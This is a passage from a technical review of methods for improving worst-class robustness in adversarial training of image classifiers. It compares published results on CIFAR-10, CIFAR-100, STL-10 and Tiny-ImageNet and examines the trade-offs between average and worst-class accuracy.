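It does not apply to ordinary training on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 training images and 8K is 800, because the expression under the root is negative. It also requires γ > 0, but many of the experiments use γ = 0.

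The factor ν is another weak point. Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices and found that ν averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16. But random matrices rarely have one class that is much worse than the rest. If nine classes were perfect and the tenth spread its errors evenly over them, ν would be 3, and the norm would be only a third of the worst-class error. The bound is a reason to try the penalty, but the experiments have to show whether it works.

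### Results of the confusion penalty

Each cell below gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for two epochs, except on CIFAR-100, where they trained from scratch. For CIFAR-100, the "before" column shows a separate TRADES model. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Images and model | Before | Penalty, γ = 0 | Penalty, γ = 0.1 |
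|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 52.5 / 23.2 | 53.5 / 36.3 | 53.4 / 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with AWP | 56.2 / 25.8 | 54.7 / 37.0 | 54.5 / 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | 61.0 / 33.8 | 61.1 / 36.3 | 60.5 / 37.8 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images, WideResNet-70-16 | 63.3 / 35.1 | 63.0 / 38.6 | 62.7 / 39.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES from scratch | 23.6 / 1 | 25.2 / 3 | 24.9 / 4 |
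| Tiny-ImageNet, generated images | 31.3 / 0 | 31.3 / 2 | 31.1 / 4 |

In the first row, the average and worst-class accuracy both rise, but two more epochs of training without the penalty might also have raised the average, and there is no control run to check this. The second row starts from a stronger model. With γ = 0, its worst class gained 11.2 points and its average fell by 1.5. If the same class was weakest before and after, the other nine lost about 3 points on average. Starting from the same model, FAAL with AWP reached the same worst-class accuracy, with an average 0.7 points lower.

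The gains are much smaller, at 2.5 to 4.2 points, for the models trained with a million generated images. Their weakest class was already at 34% or 35%, well above the 23% to 26% of the two TRADES models. The two groups differ in other ways too, but this suggests that generated images can help the weakest class as well as the easy ones.

Tiny-ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a worst-class accuracy of 4% means two correctly classified images. The gain on CIFAR-100 is two or three images, and FAAL also reached 3% on that dataset.

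A sweep of α on CIFAR-10 gives some reason for caution about exact figures. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 24.4% to 33.8%, while the average rose by less than 0.2 points. At α = 0.4, worst-class robust accuracy fell to 30.1%. These changes could partly reflect the choice of checkpoint, since Jin and colleagues report the best AutoAttack results from each run.

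The penalty raised training time from 664 to 997 seconds per epoch. Building the matrix from the previous epoch's attacked images reduced this to 705 seconds, with almost the same accuracy.

### Sharper labels for hard classes

Altering the labels can also change how strongly a network learns each class. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers this a little and shares the rest among the other classes, which discourages overconfident predictions.

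Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, tested whether the amount of label smoothing should depend on the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. In one run, every label assigned the correct class a probability of 80%. In the other, this probability was 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. With the class-dependent labels, robust accuracy under PGD in the two weakest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average robust accuracy was almost unchanged, at 52.1% and 52.4%.

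This is because, with cross-entropy, the push on the correct class's raw score equals the label's probability for that class minus the network's. If the network gives the correct class a 60% probability on an easy image under attack, the push is 0.35 with a label of 95% and 0.05 with a label of 65%. With the 65% label, training lowers the network's confidence once it exceeds 65%. Unlike a fixed class weight, softening the label reduces the push on easy images mainly once the network has learned them.

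Zhao and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, using sharper labels for the hard class and softer labels for the easy class narrows the gap in cross-entropy between them. The gap can narrow simply because the network becomes less confident about the easy class, so the theorem guarantees nothing about robust accuracy on the hard class.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, though a blurry cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Robust distillation gets more informative labels from a teacher, usually a large network that is already robust. A smaller student network learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In RSLAD, a standard version, the student is trained on both the clean image and the attacked one to match the teacher's prediction for the clean image.

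*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2023) found that students only partly inherit their teacher's fairness across classes. Its method, Fair-ARD, gives more weight in the distillation loss to classes whose images PGD can get misclassified in fewer steps.

*Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) introduced ABSLD, which changes the teacher's labels instead. It divides the teacher's raw scores z by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

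$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at τ = 5 they become 40%, 33% and 27%. After each epoch, ABSLD compares the student's loss R_k on class k with the average over classes and adjusts that class's temperature:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - 0.1\,\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\max_j |R_j - \bar{R}|}$$

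A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature, which sharpens its labels. The method keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images. The class whose loss is furthest from the average always has its temperature changed by the full 0.1, however small the gap, so the method keeps temperatures between 0.5 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. The figures are robust accuracies in percent under AutoAttack.

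| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, same for every class | 47.16 | 18.0 |
| Label smoothing, sharper for hard classes | 46.09 | 25.7 |
| RSLAD | 51.25 | 25.5 |
| RSLAD with Fair-ARD's weights | 50.69 | 25.4 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.0 |
| ABSLD with class weights | 49.96 | 31.8 |
| ABSLD with class weights and radii | 49.17 | 35.0 |

Compared with RSLAD, which uses the same teacher and basic loss, ABSLD gained 5.5 points on the worst class and lost 1.0 on average. The version with class weights and radii gained 9.5 points and lost 2.1, so the average drop per point gained on the worst class rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22. Its radii, which are up to twice the usual size for hard classes, account for 3.2 points of the gain. This is further evidence that larger radii help when the loss also includes clean images.

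Fair-ARD's weights, by contrast, lowered the average by 0.6 points and did not improve worst-class accuracy in this test. Yue and colleagues had reported worst-class gains of up to 12.3 points over earlier distillation methods and 5.3 over other fairness methods, with slightly better overall robustness. These maximum gains come from the most favourable comparisons, and RSLAD is a strong baseline, with a worst-class accuracy of 25.5% compared with 16.8% for plain adversarial training.

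For datasets with more classes, Zhao and colleagues report the mean over the weakest tenth of classes, which is less noisy than the result for a single class. On CIFAR-100, ABSLD raised this mean to 5.6%, from 3.7% with RSLAD, while the average over all classes fell from 26.5% to 25.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the weakest-tenth mean rose from 0.9% to 2.3%, and the overall average fell from 18.8% to 17.7%. The other classes therefore lost more robustness for each point gained than on CIFAR-10.

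Zhao and colleagues suggest that adjusting labels also causes less overfitting than adjusting weights or radii. In their comparison, it gave a smaller gap in cross-entropy between training and test images in every class. This would be relevant to the mismatch that Jin and colleagues describe, but cross-entropy is a poor measure of it because soft labels stop the network from becoming very confident on training images. That narrows the gap even if accuracy on new images doesn't change, so comparing accuracies would be a fairer test.

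### Distillation without the training images

A developer who has a robust teacher but not the images it learned from can use data-free distillation, in which a generator makes artificial images that the teacher recognises and the student learns from those. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the students' strong and weak classes follow the teacher's, but the differences between classes are larger.

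FERD changes the images in three ways, without changing the sharpness of the labels. First, it generates more images of the classes for which attacks reduce the teacher's margin most. In its CIFAR-10 run, the weakest class made up 31% of the samples, compared with 10% under equal sampling. Second, it trains the generator to make images whose easily attacked features don't point towards any particular wrong class. Third, it penalises the training attack for pushing too many images towards the same few classes.

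Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 39.3% average and 19.6% worst-class robust accuracy, compared with 36.4% and 18.5% for the best earlier data-free method. A smaller MobileNet-V2 student reached 38.0% and 20.1%, compared with 32.6% and 13.7%. Both measures improved, but they remain far below what students trained on real images achieve.

To isolate the effect of sampling weak classes more often, Li and colleagues removed the extra sampling and tested the student with PGD. Worst-class robust accuracy fell from 38.6% to 34.6% and average robust accuracy from 55.1% to 54.4%, while average clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The extra sampling therefore seems to improve both worst-class and average robustness while slightly lowering clean accuracy. But the full model's worst-class accuracy is 19 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the same comparison under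 AutoAttack could give quite different results.

### Should a network fit hard images less?

ABSLD and the class-weighting methods put more training emphasis on hard classes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* seems to recommend the opposite. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images partway through plain adversarial training raised average robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

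Another experiment supports the paper's view that networks memorise such images. A network that trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, while one that trained only on the other 45,000 got none of them right. Some of this difference comes from selecting images that networks often get wrong. Giving those 5,000 images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, so their correct labels had done little to help the network resist attacks.

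The paper's method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps the hard images but softens their labels. It measures an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies the clean image in the first 90 epochs. The easiest images keep a label of 100%, and the hardest get 50% in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Because hard images are concentrated in hard classes, DPLS gives those classes softer labels on average, whereas ABSLD gives them sharper ones.

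DPLS raised average robust accuracy in both the hard and the easy half of CIFAR-10's classes. When added to plain adversarial training, it raised accuracy against the A³ attack from 36.0% to 39.4% in the hard half and from 67.6% to 68.7% in the easy half. When added to TRADES, it raised the hard half by only 0.6 points, and the overall average implies a gain of about 1.6 points for the easy half. The paper gives no figure for the weakest single class, so cats could still have lost robustness.

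The two approaches can be compatible because ABSLD uses the same temperature for every cat, while DPLS singles out the images that the network can't learn robustly. The teacher's labels in ABSLD also preserve some of the distinction between images. If a teacher gives an ambiguous cat 45% for cat, 40% for dog and 15% for truck, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the label to 53%, 42% and 6%, which is still soft. At the same temperature, a clear cat with 90%, 8% and 2% ends up above 99% for cat. When the teacher is wrong, though, a lower temperature strengthens the wrong label, and Zhao and colleagues' theorem about temperatures assumes a correct teacher.

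One result does suggest a conflict. The paper compares removing the hardest 10% of all images with removing the hardest 10% within each class. Removing the hardest images overall takes more from the hard classes, and it gave higher average robust accuracy with all four measures of difficulty, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Training on fewer hard-class images may therefore raise the average, but the differences are small and the paper doesn't report the effect on those classes.

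In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues instead used data augmentation to make hard examples more varied. On CIFAR-10, their method raised a WideResNet-28-10's average robust accuracy by 2.13 points and its worst-class robust accuracy by 4.50. This fits the memorisation account, since a network can't easily memorise an image that keeps changing. The result also suggests that a developer can keep training on hard images, provided the network has to learn something general from them.

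## How the methods compare under common settings and on harder datasets

Most of the gains reported in the last three sections come from the papers that proposed the methods, and each paper used its own training schedule, baseline and attack. A developer choosing between methods needs tests in which one group trains them all and attacks them in the same way. *DAFA* contains the widest test of this kind for methods built on TRADES, although its authors designed one of the methods tested. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them all with A³. Each cell in the table gives average and worst-class accuracy in percent.

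| Method | Clean, own schedule | Robust, own schedule | Robust, shared schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0 / 65.7 | 49.8 / 21.3 | 49.8 / 21.3 |
| FRL | 83.0 / 71.9 | 44.7 / 25.8 | 47.6 / 26.5 |
| CFA | 79.8 / 65.2 | 50.8 / 27.6 | 48.3 / 27.0 |
| BAT | 87.2 / 74.0 | 45.9 / 17.8 | 45.9 / 17.6 |
| WAT | 81.0 / 70.6 | 46.3 / 28.6 | 47.0 / 28.8 |
| DAFA | 81.6 / 67.9 | 49.1 / 30.5 | 49.1 / 30.5 |

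Only CFA and DAFA are on the frontier when each method uses its own training schedule, but this comparison is misleading because the schedules differ so much. FRL fine-tuned an existing robust network for 40 epochs, while WAT trained for 100, TRADES and DAFA for 110, and CFA and BAT for 200. CFA was also the only method to use weight averaging.

On the shared schedule, CFA does worse than DAFA on both measures, and its average clean accuracy drops to 76.8%. This may be partly because the learning rate first drops at epoch 100 of 110, so the running average has only ten epochs to replace older, less accurate parameters.

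The shared schedule is DAFA's own, which could favour it, but DAFA also did better than FRL and BAT on their schedules. It reached 48.0% average and 29.1% worst-class robust accuracy on FRL's schedule, and 48.6% and 29.6% on BAT's.

Some of the remaining differences are too small to support a ranking. On the shared schedule, DAFA's worst-class robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher than WAT's, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the two may protect the weakest class equally well. But DAFA's average is 2.1 points higher, well beyond the noise. FRL and CFA are less than a point apart on both measures.

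Compared with TRADES on the same schedule, the other nine classes lose an average of 5.2 points each with FRL, 3.6 with WAT and 1.9 with DAFA, assuming that the same class is weakest under every method.

These losses don't fall mainly on the strongest class. In Jin and colleagues' AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10, FRL raised worst-class accuracy from 23.2% to 35.4% and lowered the average by 2.5 points, but the best class lost only 1.4 points. If the same classes were best and worst in both models, the other eight lost about 4.5 points on average. Classes similar to the weakest one may lose the most, which would explain this pattern, but confirming it would require the accuracy of every class.

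### Tests by other groups

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* introduced CODAT and retrained several rival methods from their public code. Every model was a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and tested with AutoAttack. The paper gives one result per model, with no measure of spread. Each cell shows average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
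| Plain adversarial training | 47.0 / 18.8 | 47.3 / 31.9 | 33.9 / 5.8 |
| TRADES | 49.5 / 24.5 | 50.5 / 29.5 | 34.7 / 9.0 |
| FRL | 46.1 / 26.4 | 47.0 / 33.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 |
| BAT | 44.9 / 21.9 | 24.6 / 15.8 | 22.0 / 3.9 |
| CFOL | 43.0 / 22.1 | 37.0 / 27.6 | 23.0 / 6.1 |
| WAT | 46.8 / 30.9 | 47.0 / 33.3 | 29.7 / 11.6 |
| CODAT | 46.6 / 32.3 | 46.3 / 38.6 | 29.5 / 13.3 |

WAT's CIFAR-10 results are the most reproducible, so a developer can be fairly confident of its trade-off between worst-class and average robustness. In Li and Liu's tests, WAT gained 8.4 points on the worst class and lost 2.6 on average compared with TRADES. It gained 7.0 and lost 2.6 in the *DAFA* re-run, and gained 6.4 and lost 2.7 in the re-run shown in the table.

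FRL is harder to judge because its results differ between papers. In the table, it gains only 1.9 points on CIFAR-10's worst class, which could be noise, and loses 3.4 on average. In the same paper's tests with a WideResNet-34-10, it did not improve the worst class (27.4%, compared with 27.7% for TRADES), and its average was 2.8 points lower. Jin and colleagues list a gain of 12.2 points for the same architecture, but their TRADES baseline scored much lower on the worst class, at 23.2%, and they reported the best result from 80 epochs of fine-tuning.

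Neither re-run reproduced BAT's gains in robustness. Sun and colleagues reported that BAT beat TRADES by 2.9 points in average robustness and 3.5 points in worst-class robustness under PGD-20. In *DAFA*'s tests, which used BAT's own schedule, BAT was 3.6 points worse than TRADES on average and 3.1 points worse on the worst class. In the table above, it is 4.6 points worse on average and 2.6 points worse on the worst class.

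A weak attack can't be the main reason for BAT's lower accuracy in the re-run on CIFAR-10, although it seemed the most likely explanation earlier. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also tested its models with PGD-100, which resembles the attack that Sun and colleagues used. TRADES averaged 52.6% in both papers, while BAT averaged 55.5% in its own paper and only 48.3% in the re-run. Changing from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered the two models' averages by similar amounts, 3.0 points for TRADES and 3.4 for BAT. Most of BAT's shortfall therefore comes from the retrained model, perhaps because of different settings or a different checkpoint.

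On SVHN, the choice of attack affects the results much more. BAT falls from 41.6% under PGD-100 to 24.6% under AutoAttack, while TRADES falls by only 6 points. BAT's high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is consistent across all three papers, at 86% to 87% on average and 74% to 75% on the worst class.

CFOL's result on STL-10, an early example in this report of average and worst-class accuracy rising together, also calls for caution. Pethick and colleagues reported average accuracy under PGD of 36.9% for plain adversarial training and 37.6% for CFOL. The re-run matched the first figure, but CFOL averaged only 26.5%. CFOL's clean accuracy in the re-run was also 13 points below the baseline's, so the network may have trained too little or with unsuitable settings. Until someone resolves this difference, the STL-10 result is weak evidence that worst-class accuracy can improve without lowering the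 average.

Jin and colleagues' comparison of 18-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Its figures for TRADES and FAAL match those in FAAL's own paper to the first decimal place, so they may have been copied. Jin and colleagues' confusion penalty reached 49.9% on average and 33.8% on the worst class, or 49.7% and 34.9% with the margin variant. Both results beat DAFA's 49.1% and 30.5%, but Jin and colleagues reported the best AutoAttack results, while *DAFA* averaged the last five epochs. Selecting a checkpoint by its test score could account for several points on the worst class.

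It is also unclear which training method the penalty was added to. Jin and colleagues say it was TRADES, but their results with the penalty set to zero are identical to those of plain adversarial training, at 47.4% and 12.9%.

Neither 2025 paper includes DAFA, so all the DAFA results here come from its own authors.

### Weight averaging on both sides

The fairest way to compare CFA and DAFA is to give both methods weight averaging and the same 200-epoch schedule, as *DAFA* does on CIFAR-10. It reports CFA results with ordinary averaging and with FAWA, which leaves out checkpoints that perform poorly on their weakest class. All figures are accuracies in percent.

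| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no averaging | 84.1 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 20.4 |
| TRADES, averaging | 84.0 | 66.9 | 50.6 | 22.2 |
| CFA, averaging | 81.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 23.2 |
| CFA, FAWA | 79.8 | 65.2 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| DAFA, averaging | 83.2 | 70.4 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| DAFA, FAWA | 82.9 | 67.7 | 50.1 | 30.5 |

When both sides of the comparison use averaging, DAFA raises worst-class robustness by 7.8 points without lowering average robustness. CFA with FAWA raises worst-class robustness by only 5.5 points, but the other nine classes lose a total of 3.9 points, compared with 7.7 for DAFA, partly because CFA also raises average robustness slightly.

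CFA lowers clean accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, so the network misclassifies 416 more of the 10,000 unperturbed test images, but it resists the attack on about 55 more images in the weakest class. The class-specific settings account for 2.3 points of the clean loss, and replacing ordinary averaging with FAWA accounts for the other 1.9. If the same class remains the weakest, the other nine lose an average of 4.4 points of clean accuracy each, compared with only 1.3 under DAFA with ordinary averaging.

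The last four rows are all on the frontier for average and worst-class robust accuracy. But the averages of CFA with FAWA and DAFA with ordinary averaging differ by only 0.15 points, or 15 test images, which is too little to base a choice on. DAFA leads by 2.3 points on the worst class. Repeated runs of these averaged models give nearly the same result, but they all use the same test images, and 1,000 new cat images could easily change the lead by a point. DAFA is also higher on both clean accuracies, where the differences are clearer.

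Adding FAWA to DAFA has little effect. It raises worst-class robust accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and lowers the average by 0.6. The effect is probably small because few of DAFA's later checkpoints are bad enough for FAWA to leave out. A checkpoint whose weakest class has a true robust accuracy of 30% would score below FAWA's 20% threshold on 100 validation images only about 1% of the time.

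*DAFA* didn't test FRL, BAT or WAT with weight averaging, so these methods may be more robust than its tables suggest. If weight averaging helped WAT as much as it helped TRADES, WAT would reach about 48.0% average robustness and 30.3% worst-class robustness. It would match DAFA on the worst class but still be 2.6 points behind on average.

### CIFAR-100 and STL-10

The favourable CIFAR-10 result only partly holds on datasets with more classes or fewer images. *DAFA* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, again using CFA's schedule. Each cell gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent.

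| Training | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, averaging | 26.8 / 1.7 | 31.8 / 7.0 |
| CFA, FAWA | 23.5 / 1.7 | 31.9 / 7.7 |
| DAFA, no averaging | 24.3 / 1.9 | 28.1 / 7.9 |
| DAFA, averaging | 26.4 / 2.2 | 30.5 / 11.0 |

On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy stays near 2% whatever the method. DAFA's gain over averaging alone is half a test image, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In *DAFA*'s main comparison, where each method used its own schedule, worst-class accuracy ranged from 0.2% for BAT to 2.3% for DAFA. Under AutoAttack in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, CFOL and CODAT reached 2% and every other method reached 1%. Jin and colleagues list values from 1% to 4%.

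The losses in average accuracy are easier to measure, and some came with almost no gain in the worst class. *DAFA* found that, on WAT's own schedule, WAT lowered the average from 25.4% to 22.7% and raised the worst class from 1.5% to 1.9%. Of the 100 classes, the weakest gained 0.4 points while the other 99 lost about 276 points in total.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports no such loss. It gives WAT an average of 26%, about 2 points above TRADES. But its four CIFAR-100 averages for WAT are all whole numbers, which is very unlikely with 10,000 test images unless they were rounded. Even allowing for rounding, the two papers' averages for WAT differ by about 3 points, so WAT's effect on average robustness on CIFAR-100 is uncertain.

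On STL-10 with averaging, DAFA raises worst-class robustness by 4.1 points and lowers average robustness by 1.2. The worst-class gain is well above the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points, but average robustness for TRADES varied by 0.9 points between runs, so the size of the drop is less certain. If the same class is weakest under both methods, the other nine lose a mean of about 1.8 points. CFA's worst-class gain of 0.7 points could easily be noise. TRADES without averaging has 28.4% average and 5.5% worst-class robustness, and adding both averaging and DAFA improves both measures.

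Methods lose more average accuracy for each point gained on the worst class on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10. Without averaging, on its own schedule, DAFA loses 0.46 points per point gained on STL-10, compared with 0.08 on CIFAR-10. In the tests in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, the loss per point gained rises from 0.4 on CIFAR-10 to 1.2 on STL-10 for CODAT, and from 0.4 to 1.9 for WAT. STL-10 has 500 labelled training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. With so few examples, extra emphasis on a weak class may lead the network to memorise its images without learning features that work on new ones.

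### Other attacks and larger image sets

Nearly all of these tests use attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. Jin and colleagues also trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, with a radius of 128/255. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training reached 68.0% on average and 42.6% on the worst class, and the confusion penalty reached 69.5% and 47.5%. FAAL with plain adversarial training gained 1.6 points on the worst class but lost 2.5 on average. The test has no TRADES baseline, so we can't tell how much of the confusion penalty's gain comes from the penalty itself.

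None of the papers discussed here reports worst-class robust accuracy for a class-specific method trained on the full ImageNet. Sun and colleagues tested BAT on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. BAT's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.0% on average and 19.9% on the worst class, compared with 42.6% and 18.1% for TRADES. These gains are small and, given BAT's record on CIFAR-10, need to be checked with a stronger attack.

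Jin and colleagues used the full ImageNet dataset, but only with ordinary training. They divided the classes into easy, medium and hard groups. The confusion penalty raised clean accuracy on the hard group from 59.4% to 62.3% and lowered it by about 1.5 points on each of the other two. Overall accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The penalty is therefore worth testing with adversarial training, though the result could be different under attack.

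Such a test would need a measure other than worst-class accuracy. The mean over the weakest tenth of classes, which Zhao and colleagues use, would show progress more reliably. ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 images per class, so a class with a true robust accuracy of 5% would score zero about 8% of the time. With dozens of such classes, the measured worst-class accuracy would almost always be zero.

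### Classes of unequal size

Real image datasets often have many images of a few classes and very few of the rest, a pattern called a long tail. A class can then be weak because it is rare, because it resembles other classes, or both. How much helping a weak class lowers average robustness depends partly on whether the average counts every class equally or in proportion to how common it is.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Taming the Long Tail*, derive the difference between the two. If class 1 is the most common, P_i is the share of images in class i, and E_i is its robust error, then

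$$E_{\text{equal}} - E_{\text{frequency}} = \sum_{i=2}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{K} - P_i\right)(E_i - E_1)$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses a surrogate loss to minimise the error weighted by class frequency. If rare classes have much higher errors than the common one, the error with all classes weighted equally can stay high even after successful training.

In this example, two classes each have a standard deviation of 1, and after the attack their means lie 1 unit either side of a midpoint. If one class is ten times as common as the other, training moves the threshold 1.15 units from the midpoint towards the rare class, past that class's mean. The table compares robust accuracy, in percent, for this threshold and for one at the midpoint.

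| Threshold | Common class | Rare class | Equally weighted average | Frequency-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 98.4 | 44.0 | 71.2 | 93.5 |
| Midpoint | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Moving the threshold to the midpoint raises the equally weighted average by 12.9 points but lowers the average weighted by class frequency by 9.4. A developer who measures the equally weighted average will therefore see no overall loss from improving the rare class, even though the common class loses 14.3 points. A developer who expects the same mix of classes after deployment, with attacks spread evenly over the images, will see a large loss. If an attacker can choose the class, the rare class's accuracy is more relevant than either average.

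Zhang and colleagues aim to improve the equally weighted measure. Their method, RobustLT, gives rare classes larger training radii. It also adjusts the attack's strength at each training step, because their bound on robust error gets worse when the attacked images change a lot between steps.

The theory supports adjusting the radii only within a limited range. It distinguishes features that the test attack can typically flip from more reliable ones that it can't. Training is guaranteed to shift weight towards the reliable features only if each class's radius is large enough to flip the unreliable features but too small to flip the reliable ones. When one class is far more common than another, correcting the imbalance may require a larger difference in radii than this range allows.

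RobustLT also needs a stronger baseline than plain adversarial training. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier methods for long-tailed data get much of their benefit from balanced softmax. During training, balanced softmax raises the raw scores of common classes according to their frequency, so the network must learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. The developer removes the adjustment at test time. In a two-class problem, this moves the boundary back much as unequal radii do, so tests of RobustLT should measure how much it adds to balanced softmax.

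Zhang and colleagues report gains in both robustness and balance, but common classes may still have lost accuracy, since an equally weighted average can rise even when those classes do worse. Jin and colleagues found such a loss on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, without adversarial training. Their confusion penalty raised clean accuracy on the rarest classes from 8.9% to 31.2% and lowered it on the most common ones from 66.1% to 61.3%. A similar breakdown under AutoAttack, with both averages, would show how much robustness is lost in exchange for gains on rare classes.
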